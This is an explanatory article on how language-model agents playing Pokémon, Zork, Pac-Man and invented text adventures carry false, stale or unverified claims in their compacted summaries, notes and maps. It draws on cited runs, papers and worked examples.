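# False and unverified game state in summaries written by language model agents

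## How an agent keeps a written account of a game

A language model agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Developers and researchers have had such agents play Pokémon, text adventures, grid worlds and Pac-Man. In a long game, an agent has to keep track of many details, such as what each guard wants, which corridor was a dead end and whether the party already has the item that opens the next area. The model retains nothing between calls, so it works from the text and images that the program gives it each time. In a long game, much of that text is the model's own earlier account of where it is, what it holds and what it has achieved. This account is the agent's state summary. It can contain statements that are false in the game or that the game never showed, and the model chooses its next moves partly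 based on them.

### The loop, and the limit on what a model can read

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most current agents follow. A program sends the model an input. The model replies with text and, if needed, a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or press a button. The program executes the request, adds the result to its stored record and calls the model again. In a game, the result is an observation, meaning the text, screenshot or data that the game returns after an action.

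A very small invented text adventure is enough to follow the cycle through.

| Step | Action | What the game shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | Hall. Exits lead north and east. |
| 2 | go north | Kitchen. There is a rusty key here, and a trapdoor. |
| 3 | take key | Taken. |
| 4 | open trapdoor | It is locked. |
| 5 | go south | Hall. |
| 6 | go east | Garden. There is a closed shed here. |

These six lines are the log, the unedited record of actions and observations. A model can reread six lines before every move, but not the log of a whole Pokémon game, because every model has a context window, a hard limit on how much input it can take in a single call. The limit is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that agents often keep the full transcript in storage but cannot fit all of it into one call. A model also reasons less well as its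 input grows, an effect known as context rot, so the useful window is often much smaller than the official one.

Rereading the full log and writing a new summary before every move would be impractical for an agent playing a game. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, run on Claude Fable 5, a model with a context window of 1,000,000 tokens. A new 100,000-token summary would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes to generate for each query.

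Agents use compaction, which means they replace the long history with a shorter summary and continue from there. The next compaction summarizes material that includes the previous summary. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, prints the prompt its agents receive. The model must write a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the task, covering progress and key decisions, important constraints or observations, what remains to be done, and any critical data. The harness then removes everything from the model's input except the original task description, the new summary, and the most recent action and observation. An observation from the opening minutes of a game therefore reaches the model on turn 5,000 only if every summary in between included it.

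The instruction does not require the summariser to say where each statement came from. This matters because prompts of this kind call for decisions and next steps, so the summary mixes facts from the environment with the summariser's own reasoning, and the agent cannot tell them apart later (Min and Chen, 2026, *Prune the Summary, Not the History*).

Some systems shorten a history by dropping old messages and keeping the rest word for word. Tirmazi and colleagues call this selection and contrast it with generation, where the output may contain words that appear nowhere in the original. Selection can lose a line about a locked trapdoor or keep a line that is out of date, but it cannot add a sentence that was never in the history, as a language model can when it writes a summary.

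In both selection and generation, the agent also commits to a shortened history before it is clear what it will need. In the Garden after step 6, for example, the model has no information about whether the next hundred moves will depend on the shed or the trapdoor.

Shortening a game log is not a mistake in itself, because most of the log is unnecessary, but it is difficult to keep the part the agent needs. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a search for small programs that update a running state after each step, which replaces the full history. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text environments built around household tasks and school science experiments, the compact states often preserved the performance of a reference agent while substantially reducing the model's input. The amount by which the input could be cut varied considerably between families of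 tasks.

### Harness and notes

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a harness as a program that executes an agentic loop by assembling the model's input, sending it to the model and carrying out the tool calls that come back. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), adds that the harness decides which observations reach the model and how state persists, which matters most for game state. The same model can therefore play much better or worse under a different harness, and comparing two Pokémon runs usually means comparing two harnesses as well as two models.

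Many harnesses also let the model keep notes in files or entries that it writes, edits and deletes itself, and that survive compaction. Anthropic's developer documentation treats compaction and memory as separate tools. Compaction distills what is in the context window, while memory keeps structured notes in external storage. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes a harness that relies almost entirely on notes. On each turn the model gets one screenshot and its own notes, and its only tool is pressing buttons. The model has to rediscover on the screen anything it wrote down wrongly or left out of its notes.

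Models differ in how they use this freedom. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, which uses Pokémon as its example, reports that an early model, Sonnet 3.5, treated its notes as a transcript, recording what characters said rather than what mattered. Hu relays the figures in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still stuck in the second town. At the same step count, the later Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into directories and three gym badges. Opus 4.6 kept tidier notes and played better, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the progress came from the notes.

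A harness can also clear the context window and start a new agent from a written handoff. Anthropic distinguishes this reset from compaction, in which the same agent continues with a shortened history. The distinction makes little difference to the problem of false game state, because in both cases the next call receives prose that an earlier call wrote.

### The Gemini Plays Pokémon harness

The best-documented case from 2025 is Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to an emulator running Pokémon Blue. Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes the loop. The harness captures a screenshot, draws a grid over it and reads some game data from the emulator's memory, including the player's position and the state of the party. It sends all this to the model, which either answers directly or passes the problem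 to another instance of Gemini prompted to find paths or solve boulder puzzles. The harness translates the answer into button presses, waits for the game to update and begins again.

An appendix to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the agent's memory works. Actions accumulate in the context for 100 turns, then a summary replaces them. The summaries also stay in the context, and every 1,000 turns the harness compresses them again. The model also tracks three main goals (primary, secondary and tertiary) and several additional ones, covering contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. A second instance of Gemini periodically critiques the play, and an automatic map records explored tiles.

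Suppose that on turn 40 the agent talks to a character who wants an item. For the next 60 turns, the model can still draw on the original text of the conversation. From turn 100 it has only a summary, if the summariser included the conversation at all. After turn 1,000 it has a summary of that summary. If that text is then compressed again along with newer summaries, the account is rewritten a third time at turn 2,000. The model never goes back to the original text from turn 40.

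Data from the emulator's memory limits the damage from some errors in the summaries. If a summary puts the player in the wrong town, the next turn's data will include the correct position. The data does not include what a character wanted several hundred turns ago. In June 2025 the harness did not yet let the model write its own notes either, though *Gemini Plays Pokemon* lists that as an idea on the roadmap. Such details were recorded in the summaries and the goals.

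A goal is not a claim, but it can depend on one. For example, "Use the rusty key on the shed" makes sense only if the key might fit. A wrong belief can therefore be present in the goal list as well as in the summary. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for misinformation about the game that has spread through both.

### Notation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, studied an agent that plays Pac-Man and wrote its loop in symbols that fit the other games equally well. At step $t$ the game has a true state $s_t$, which is everything the game program holds at that moment, including what the player cannot see. The game supplies an observation $o_t$ and feedback $e_t$ on the preceding action. The agent then does three things:

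$$z_t = V(o_t)$$

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, z_t, e_t)$$

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t)$$

$V$ is perception. It turns the raw observation into an interpretation $z_t$, for instance "there is a wall to the left". $U$ is the update rule, which combines the previous maintained state $m_{t-1}$ with the new interpretation and the feedback to produce the maintained state $m_t$. The policy $\pi$ picks the action $a_t$ from the current observation and the maintained state. (In the original, the policy can also receive a list of candidate routes when the harness proposes them.)

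For a language model agent, $m_t$ is the summary, the notes, the goals and any recent turns the harness has not yet compacted. On most turns $U$ only appends the latest exchange, but on a compaction turn it rewrites nearly everything. One model call may perform both $V$ and $U$, reading the screen and writing the record together. Where the harness reads positions from the emulator's memory, ordinary code performs part of $V$. Feedback and observation also often arrive together. In a text adventure, for example, the feedback "It is locked" is the next text on the screen. It is convenient to let $e_t$ include the command that produced the reply, because "Garden" alone does not establish that the Garden is east of another location.

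None of the three equations has the true state $s_t$ on its right-hand side. The agent learns about it only through $o_t$ and $e_t$. But the old account $m_{t-1}$ is an input to the new one at every step, so a mistake in it stays until an update removes it. Wang and colleagues likewise note that misreadings can persist in the maintained state and affect later decisions.

An error can occur in any of the three functions. Suppose the agent in the small adventure is back in the Kitchen, trying to climb down through the locked trapdoor. If the game has pictures, the model may have mistaken a shut trapdoor for an open one, which is an error in $V$. The model may instead have read "It is locked" correctly but recorded the attempt to open the trapdoor as a success in the summary, which is an error in $U$. Or the account may have been correct and the model chose a useless action anyway, which is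 an error in $\pi$. The agent's behavior looks the same in all three cases, but a bad update or a misreading that gets written down leaves a false sentence for later steps to read, while a poor choice of action doesn't affect the account's accuracy.

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the same situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its world and must therefore maintain a belief state, its own picture of that world. The survey's version keeps the belief state and the external memory as separate quantities, each updated in every loop. In the game agents here, the two are nearly the same, since text is what carries over from call to call. A state summary usually contains flat statements such as "the trapdoor is open", with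 no indication of how certain they are, whereas a textbook belief state holds probabilities.

### Kinds of claim

Suppose the harness compacts the small adventure after step 6, and the model writes a summary with six claims. A claim is one statement about the game that could be true or false.

| Claim in the summary | What the log contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I am in the Garden. | The last move led to the Garden. | Supported |
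| 2. I hold the rusty key. | "Taken", and no later action that drops it. | Supported |
| 3. The Garden is east of the Hall. | Going east from the Hall led to the Garden. | Supported |
| 4. The trapdoor is open. | "It is locked." | Contradicted |
| 5. A cellar lies below the trapdoor. | Nothing. | Unverified |
| 6. The key opens the shed. | Nothing; no attempt to use the key. | Unverified |

A claim is supported if the observations in the log indicate that it is true, contradicted if they conflict with it, and unverified if they do not settle it. These labels depend on the log, while the claim's truth depends on $s_t$. There may well be a cellar under the trapdoor, which would make claim 5 true but still unverified. A supported claim can also be false if a character in the game lies and the summary repeats the lie as fact.

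The labels also depend on the assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The agent took the key at step 3 and never dropped it, so it presumably still has the key at step 6. Nothing after step 4 suggests that anyone has opened the trapdoor, so it is presumably still closed. Both inferences would be weaker in a game where thieves can take items and doors open on timers.

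The distinction between unverified and false claims is the easiest one in the table to lose, and losing it has practical consequences. Claim 6 is a reasonable guess, since adventure games seldom include a key for no reason and the agent is holding this one next to a shed. Testing it would take a move or two. "The rusty key may open the shed, not tried yet" would have been a good entry because it marks the guess as untested and shows how to test it. Stated as fact, the claim obscures the possibility that the key opens the trapdoor, which is the only thing the log shows to be locked; the shed is merely closed. The agent never tried the key on the trapdoor, and a reader of claims 4 and 6 would see no reason to, since they say that the trapdoor is already open and the key belongs to the shed. Marking unverified claims is better than deleting them all, because it keeps the useful guesses without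 presenting them as facts.

A stale claim was once true but stayed in the account after the game changed and made it false. If the model had noted at step 2 that the rusty key was in the Kitchen, and had not updated the note after picking the key up, the note would be stale from step 3 onwards. Checking the summary against the log would find this error, because the log contains the game's reply, "Taken". But a shop may restock or a character may leave while the player is elsewhere. The log then still supports the old claim, and only a new observation or access to the true game state can show that it is stale.

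The six claims in the summary also leave out facts, such as the Kitchen being north of the Hall. An omission has no truth value, so a check that goes through the claims one at a time will miss it, but it can still hurt the agent. The summary includes a trapdoor but not its room, so an agent that decides to go back will have to search for it. That search is short with two exits from the Hall, but it might not be in a cave system with several floors. An omission matters only if the agent later needs the missing information, so leaving out the wording of "Taken" does no harm.

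Lin and colleagues describe a category that partly overlaps with these labels, memorization hallucination, in which the agent assumes its memory is accurate without validating it and so relies on outdated, fabricated or conflated content. They divide it into retrieval hallucinations, which bring up irrelevant or non-existent information, and update hallucinations, which wrongly modify or delete stored content. One cause they list is compression, which can produce summaries that are too general or that drop or distort crucial details. "The trapdoor is open" would count as a faulty update, and a stale note about the key would count as outdated content.

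The survey's category describes how an agent treats its memory, whereas "contradicted" and "unverified" describe how a sentence compares with a log. An agent with claim 4 in its summary might return to the Kitchen, look at the trapdoor before planning any descent, and correct the entry. Its summary contained a contradicted claim until then, but the agent did not rely on that claim unchecked, so its behavior falls outside the survey's definition. An agent that instead spends the next fifty moves looking for a lantern to light the cellar fits the definition, even if the cellar turns out to exist.

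## Where false entries come from

The log of the small text adventure shows that claim 4, "the trapdoor is open", is wrong, but not how it got into the summary. The model may have misread the screen or added something it learned in training about a similar game. It may also have read the screen correctly, then recorded something it intended or inferred as if it had happened. These causes often combine, and the sentence looks the same whichever produced it. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where someone could compare an entry with what the agent had seen when writing it.

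### Misreading the screen

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to play Pac-Man. They measured misreading directly by separately testing how well it could copy a screenshot into a grid of symbols. Each cell of the maze gets one symbol, such as # for a wall, a dot for a pellet or an underscore for empty floor. A question mark stands for a cell hidden by a character or the score bar. A copy counted as exact only if every cell was right.

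A version whose visual part had trained on mazes of a single size copied 256 of the 531 test screenshots exactly (48.2%). Training on several sizes raised this to 401 (75.5%), and further training of the language part, with the visual part frozen, raised it to 427 (80.4%). That last step helped less on unfamiliar mazes, where the score rose from 50 to 51 out of 64 for a new family of layouts and from 182 to 189 out of 216 for new sizes. Even the best version got at least one cell wrong in about a fifth of the test screenshots.

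Scoring whole maps reveals errors that matter but that an average over cells hides. In another test, the model read 24 screenshots three times each, with some randomness in its answers. It got 37,797 of 37,800 cells right. Each wrong cell was in a different map, so three of the 72 maps were wrong. Two had a gap in the outer wall, and one had a door where there was a ghost. A program that plans routes on such a map could send Pac-Man towards a gap that does not exist.

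A misreading does the most damage when the agent stores it. In this experiment, the harness kept the map in code rather than in prose and asked the model for the characters' positions after each action. The model once placed Pac-Man correctly at row 17, column 16, but it also reported five ghosts in a game with four, so the harness rejected the answer and fell back on a reading of the whole map. That reading put Pac-Man one cell too far right, at row 17, column 17. The stored map correctly had a wall there, but the update rule treated any cell Pac-Man occupied as passable and replaced the wall with floor. The next reading placed Pac-Man correctly, but the wall was still missing from the map.

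The assumption behind the update was reasonable, since Pac-Man cannot stand inside a wall, but it turned a brief error about a moving character into a lasting error about the maze. Checking the map against the model's earlier text answers might not reveal the error, because one of those answers puts Pac-Man at [17, 17]. A reliable check would need the screenshot or the game's true state. Wang and colleagues present this as a single case that shows how an error spreads, and do not estimate how often this happens. The same scene also contains a ghost overlapping a wall, an engine fault they could not explain.

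They also compared agents whose harness read the game state from the engine with agents whose harness worked it out from screenshots. Each table cell gives the number of games, out of 64 on one fixed maze, in which the agent ate all the ordinary pellets.

| Version | Source of the state | No extra lives | Three extra lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Game engine | 28 | 57 |
| Early | Screenshots | 0 | 0 |
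| Later | Game engine | 26 | 60 |
| Later | Screenshots and feedback from the game | 19 | 55 |

Wang and colleagues warn that other components of the two early systems differed as well, so the early rows don't isolate the effect of misreading the screen. The harness also aborted 14 and 34 of the early screenshot games. The later screenshot system stored walls, pellets and characters separately, so a mistake about Pac-Man's position could no longer erase a wall. It also received more feedback, including how far Pac-Man had just moved. Its remaining errors concerned the ghosts. It came within seven and five games of the engine-fed version, so screenshots alone cannot explain the early zeros. This second comparison is also confounded, because the screenshot system made 16,420 and 25,810 additional model calls to read the screen.

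Some facts are not visible in a screenshot. In this version of Pac-Man, a normal ghost's pupils point towards Pac-Man rather than in the direction the ghost is moving. Wang and colleagues gave the model the current and previous screenshots and asked which way each ghost was heading. Among the ghosts they could match reliably, the model gave a definite direction 21 times. It answered "up" every time and was right twice. Simple code that compared each ghost's successive positions was right in 23 of the 27 cases where it gave a direction. The sample came from only twelve moments in one game, but it shows that a model may fill in a field with a definite value without a good basis for it.

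The evidence on misreading is less exact for Pokémon, because much of it comes from viewers who described what they saw in detail but did not count errors systematically. They were watching Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream run by David Hershey of Anthropic, in which successive Claude models played Pokémon Red. In the Team Rocket Hideout, an enemy base, Claude Opus 4.5 spent hours looking for an elevator and at one point announced that it had found the elevator while looking at a pair of tables. It also mistook a gray wall for the elevator, although it had seen the real one earlier.

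In Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building, the player has to find a Card Key on the ground. The harness had labelled the spot as a character or an item, but Opus 4.5 repeatedly walked past it and sometimes dismissed it as an unimportant character. The model spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with about 29,000 in the whole game up to that point. Poor vision only partly explains this, because the model also consistently treated items on the ground as worthless and so had little reason to look closely.

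Viewers disagreed about a similar failure in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. According to one account, Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 could not see the switches. According to another, Opus 4.6 noticed that a tile looked different but often dismissed it as an item or decoration. If the second account is right, the model misinterpreted what it saw, and better vision alone would not have fixed the problem.

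Viewers also noticed that Opus 4.5 seemed to hallucinate more when it was close to where it expected its goal to be. In most of the Hideout, it could tell green boxes from the arrow tiles that spin the player around. Near the elevator, it kept trying to step onto the boxes and overlooked two arrow tiles to its left that were the only way forward. It stood there dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. An agent makes more mistakes where it spends more time, which could explain part of the pattern, but the confusion between boxes and arrows suggests that expectation also played a role. In the equation $z_t = V(o_t)$, perception depends only on the current observation, but a language model reads a screenshot together with its goals and notes. If the notes place an elevator nearby, they can make the model more likely to mistake a pair of tables for it.

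Opus 4.7, which finished the game in May 2026, made fewer such errors. It could see the switches in Victory Road and the trees the player has to cut down, and after zooming in it could tell which way the arrow tiles pointed. Hallucinations near an expected goal also seemed rarer. The harness also had new tools for enlarging part of the screen and saving screenshots, but viewers reported that the model could see the switches without enlarging them. It still mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out how to use the Card Key until it came back later.

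In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 mistook the Pokémon Center, where the player heals the team, for the shop because its roof was blue. The model saw the color correctly but applied the color scheme of later Pokémon games, in which shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centers have red ones.

### Knowledge from training

Knowledge of this kind is in the functions $V$, $U$ and $\pi$ themselves, not in their inputs, because the same trained model often reads the screen, writes the summary and chooses the action. The model can therefore add a claim to the summary that no observation prompted, and the log will not show where the claim came from.

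The sources of false entries are easier to see in Gemini's run through Pokémon Blue than in Claude's, because vision mattered less. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble using the Game Boy's pixels directly, so the harness supplied the necessary information as text from the emulator's memory. Joel Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and the model played about as well without them. Misread images are therefore unlikely to explain most of its false beliefs.

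The best-known of these beliefs concerned an item called TEA. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In FireRed and LeafGreen, the remakes of the original games, the guard wants TEA instead, an item that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless concluded several times that it had to find the TEA, and spent many hours searching for it or trying to give it to the guard.

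The false belief that the guard wanted TEA was hard to correct because so much of it was right. The guard was thirsty and would let the player through in return for something to drink, which was consistent with the belief. Searching a building without finding TEA was only weak evidence against it, since the item could be in the next building. A false claim about a nearby door is much easier to refute, because the agent only has to try the door.

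For the second run, Zhang's prompt told the model to act like someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where wild Pokémon appear. Google says this appears to have worked at least partially, because the second run avoided several hallucinations from other games. It adds that the instruction may have hurt performance in a few critical places by making the model less able to use correct knowledge. This is plausible, since much of what a model remembers about Pokémon is true. Viewers attribute part of Gemini's early lead over Claude to Gemini having memorized that the player leaves Cerulean City by cutting down a tree on the east side.

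The first run took 813 hours and the second took 406.5, but this difference is weak evidence about the effect of the newcomer prompt. Zhang was still developing the harness during the first run, while the second used the finished harness and a different version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measuring the prompt's effect would require several runs with it and several without it, on the same harness and model.

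In 2026, Hu tried a stricter instruction with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, telling it not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon games. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, and the harness supplied only screenshots and the model's own notes. At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, the model wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It added that the player should then go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The player did not receive the parcel until turn 219.

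All of this turned out to be correct, and the rival picked Charmander on the next turn. But at turn 78, the entry about the parcel was as unverified as Gemini's entry about TEA. Both models had recalled the plot of FireRed. Fable 5 was playing FireRed, where a note about TEA would also have been right, but Gemini was playing the older game. Neither note contains anything a later call could use to determine whether the recalled plot matched the game being played.

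Hu doubts that any prompt could prevent this, because even recognizing a dialog box or a health bar requires prior knowledge. He adds that Fable 5 arguably followed the wording of the rule, since it wrote down its prediction, waited for the screen to confirm it and never let memory override what it saw. This is compatible with the partial success Google reports. An instruction may make a model less likely to act on remembered facts without stopping it from remembering them.

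Smaller models recalled the games less accurately. Hu ran a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on Pokémon Crystal, and it wrongly identified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where the original games begin. A different Qwen model played FireRed and named the three starting Pokémon as Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko, none of which is a starter in that game. Such errors should be easier to catch than the TEA error, because the real starters soon appear on the screen.

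In *The Brave Wanderer*, the same blogger, qingze, then had Fable 5 play Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made FireRed modification from January 2026 in which the player joins the villains. Fable 5 was unlikely to remember a guide for this game. The harness and the 2,000-turn limit were the same as before.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 turns | First gym badge, then Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
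| Estimated equivalent in human play | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Output per turn | 257 tokens | 461 tokens |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialog | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The model updated its notes about as often in both games, but in the unfamiliar one it needed the notes for information that it could otherwise have remembered, and they did not always provide it. At turn 456 the model stood in front of a building that it described as looking like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. At turn 1,570 it noted that a character in a side quest was at the Pokémon Center on that island. At turn 1,968 it was still wondering in its notes whether an unexplored staircase might lead to the town and the Center. This is mainly an omission, since the notes were missing a place that the model had already seen. In FireRed, the model could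 have filled such a gap from its memory of the map.

These runs cannot show how much the missing knowledge hurt the model's play. There was only one run per game, and single runs can vary a lot. The games also differ in difficulty, and qingze notes that the warehouse maze at the start of the modified game is much harder than Pallet Town. The setting was not entirely new either, because the player's base reuses a building from FireRed, and Fable 5 remembered that the original had doors with passwords. The count of "blocked" measures how often the model used the word, which may not match how often it walked into something. qingze proposes a better test, which would keep the look of FireRed but rearrange its map so that remembered directions would be wrong.

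In one run, the name "Oak's Parcel" was in the notes before the game had shown it, so it cannot have come from the screen. It would take many more runs to establish how often this happens and how often the remembered detail is wrong.

### Intended and inferred results recorded as observations

In claims 4 to 6 of the running example, the summary presents something the model intended or inferred as though the game had shown it. These errors do not depend on a misread picture or a half-remembered game, because the text adventure is unambiguous and invented.

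Claim 4, "the trapdoor is open", gives the intended result of an action that failed. In a real transcript, the model would probably have written several sentences about opening the trapdoor and climbing down before it entered the command. The summariser's input would then contain both this detailed plan and the three-word reply "It is locked". If the summariser follows the plan, it wrongly records the trapdoor as open.

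Games controlled by buttons give the model more chances to make this mistake. In the FireRed run, Hu found that 85% of Fable 5's calls contained more than one button press, and the average was 3.3. The model saw a new screenshot only after the whole sequence. Suppose it presses "up" five times to walk down a corridor, and a character starts talking to it after the second step. The remaining presses do not move the player, so a note that says "walked five steps north" records the command rather than the result. Fable 5 found a version of this problem in the modified game and noted that screen transitions discard button presses that are still waiting.

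A summary may record an action that the game never received. A model may write that it is pressing a button without making the tool call that would press it. Hu's harness discards such replies and repeats the request with the same screenshot, which keeps the described action out of the history, where it could encourage more replies of the same kind. Fable 5 needed fewer than ten repeat requests for badly formed replies in 2,000 turns. A limit on reply length can have a similar effect. In an early run, the limit cut the model off 32 times while it was still reasoning, before it made the tool call. If a harness kept these incomplete replies, a summariser would have to detect that no response from the game followed the announced action. Hu gives no figure for how often an action that never happened ends up in a summary.

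Claim 5, "a cellar lies below the trapdoor", is an inference from what trapdoors are usually for. The Pac-Man agent made a comparable inference about cells it could not see. Wang and colleagues had it read the whole map 20 times over three short games, and 18 of the readings were exact. In the other two, it recorded a hidden cell as empty floor. The model had been trained with a symbol for hidden cells, so the format did not force it to guess. Floor may have been a sensible guess, but an agent that reads "empty" has no reason to look again, as it would if the entry were "hidden".

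Ordinary code can make unwarranted inferences too. Wang and colleagues replayed the actions of three games, which lasted 64, 173 and 168 steps, and compared the stored pellet positions with the true ones. An earlier version of their memory had pellet errors in 0, 80 and 159 frames. A revised version had none in any of the 405 steps. It received the location of each eaten pellet relative to Pac-Man's previous position, which is more informative than a signal that he has eaten one. It also processed the pellet before any death in the same step. Otherwise, the program could receive a correct report that Pac-Man had eaten a pellet but remove one from his starting point, because the death had already returned him there. The test does not show how much each change contributed, because the feedback and the update rule changed together.

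Claim 6, "the key opens the shed", turns a possible explanation into a fact. Hu describes a more damaging example from an early run, in which a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It had observed only that some button presses had not moved the player. In Hu's experience, the usual reasons are a wall, an open menu the model has not noticed, or some other wrong assumption. The note left out where the player had been standing and what the model had tried, and turned a temporary problem into a general rule about the game. The model relied on the note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run.

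General rules are also among the most useful things an agent can write down. On Route 1 in FireRed, Fable 5 could not go north past a ledge. It tried different points along the ledge, found a gap, and noted that the player can cross ledges only downwards and has to use the gaps to go up. Like the local model, it started with a few failed moves and ended with a rule, but before writing the rule down it looked for a place where its first impression was wrong and found one.

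## Errors in maps drawn from moves

Finding the gap in the ledge on Route 1 gave Fable 5 one fact about how places connect. An agent needs hundreds of such facts to find its way around a large game. In a text adventure, it can store them as a directed graph, in which each room is a node and each move between rooms is an edge labelled with the command. The edges have a direction because a way from A to B does not guarantee a way from B to A. The log of the small adventure supports three edges:

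- Hall, north → Kitchen
- Kitchen, south → Hall
- Hall, east → Garden

The agent has walked both ways between the Hall and the Kitchen. It has not yet left the Garden, so the graph has no edge out of it, although most players would assume that west leads back to the Hall.

### How an edge goes wrong

After a move, the agent adds a triple $(u, a, v)$ to its map, where $u$ is the room it was in, $a$ is the command and $v$ is the room it is in now. To fill in $v$, it has to decide from the new description whether it moved at all and whether it has been in this room before. It takes $u$ from its own earlier record, so if that record is wrong, the new triple will probably be wrong too.

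The table shows the typical errors. Two of them depend on a few invented moves after step 6, in which the agent tries to climb through the trapdoor and later finds a second room called "Hall" upstairs.

| Error | Entry in the map | What the game has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a move that failed | Kitchen, down → Cellar | The trapdoor is locked, and the agent is still in the Kitchen. |
| Assuming that the opposite direction leads back | Garden, west → Hall | East leads from the Hall to the Garden. |
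| Merging two rooms | Hall, west → Bedroom, entered for the downstairs Hall | The Bedroom is west of the upstairs Hall. |
| Splitting one room | Entrance, east → Garden, with the Hall as a separate room | The agent reached the Garden from the same Hall that leads to the Kitchen. |
| Adding an exit never tried | Garden, in → Shed | There is a closed shed in the Garden. |

Both entries about leaving the Garden may turn out to be right, so they are unverified rather than false. Each edge on the map looks reasonable, but the map contains no route from the Kitchen to the Garden because it records one room as two, the Hall and the "Entrance", with no connection between them.

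Models also add rooms that do not exist. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT read the first 70 steps of a correct solution to Zork I, a well-known text adventure from 1980. When the researchers asked where the player would be after entering the house and going west, it named a "trophy room". The correct answer is the Living Room, which contains a trophy case.

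### Passages that do not reverse

Zork is a good test of mapping because its passages can twist, so going north and then south may lead somewhere new. Some of its exits also close. A trap door leads down from the Living Room to the Cellar, but it crashes shut behind the player, and someone bars it from above. At that point, the edge between the two rooms runs only from the Living Room to the Cellar. A chimney leads from an underground studio up to the Kitchen, but only if the player is carrying very little, a condition that a plain edge cannot record.

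An agent that assumes every passage works in both directions will sometimes be wrong, but models also often fail to work out the way back when they could. Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT where a single move would lead. It was right 75.0% of the time for moves it had read about, but only 29.1% of the time for the same moves in reverse. For two moves in a row, the figures were 50.0% and 10.0%.

Two years later, *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger models on 25 games by Infocom, the publisher of Zork I, and found a similar weakness. In *Wishbringer*, the player climbs a cliff and can get down by reversing the directions used on the way up. Most of the models struggled to do this. The harness kept the full history in their input, so compaction cannot explain the failure.

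An agent can avoid both errors by marking the reverse edge as "not tried", like the guess about the key and the shed.

### Rooms with the same name

Room names don't reliably show whether two rooms are the same. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *MANGO* when they mapped 53 text games by hand. In the game *Night*, hallways on different floors are all called "Hall". They looked up each room's identification number in the game's source code and gave the hallways longer names, such as one for the north end of the first floor. They also used the numbers to find rooms that an annotator had given several names. An agent that sees only the game's text doesn't have these numbers.

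The maze in Zork I is an extreme case, because the game describes its rooms as "twisty little passages, all alike". *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.5 planning to drop items there to mark its path. The plan was sound, because a dropped item makes a room recognizable. Gerrits considers it redundant, since the model could retrace its steps from the chat history. But the history contains only the commands and a series of identical descriptions, so it doesn't show whether two visits were to the same room, and the passages may not reverse. But in one run the model dropped its lantern, and later entered a dark area without a light.

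An agent that marks rooms with objects must also remember where it left each object. Phan and colleagues found that models playing Zork I dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later recalled dropping it in the Studio.

### How errors add up over a route

A map can be mostly right and still give bad directions. Suppose each recorded edge is right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. A route of 20 edges is then wholly right with probability

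$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Probability that an edge is right | 5-edge route | 20-edge route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Routes of 20 moves are plausible in a large game. Ding and colleagues' map of Zork I has 84 locations and 166 edges, and its paths average 20.79 moves. This average covers every path that visits no room twice, including long detours, so the shortest route between two rooms would usually take fewer moves.

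The assumption of independence fails in several ways, most seriously because a mistake about the agent's position affects the edges that follow. Ding and colleagues had GPT-3.5 convert the text of six games into edges. When it completed one edge at a time, after seeing the first five steps as examples, it was right 70.5% of the time. When it had to produce the whole sequence, its success rate was 6.3%. They attribute this to each mistake making all later steps wrong. The second test also included no examples, but a rough calculation shows that their explanation could account for the drop. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.705 completes about 2.4 steps on average before its first mistake. If all later steps count as wrong, its success rate on a 40-step sequence is 6%.

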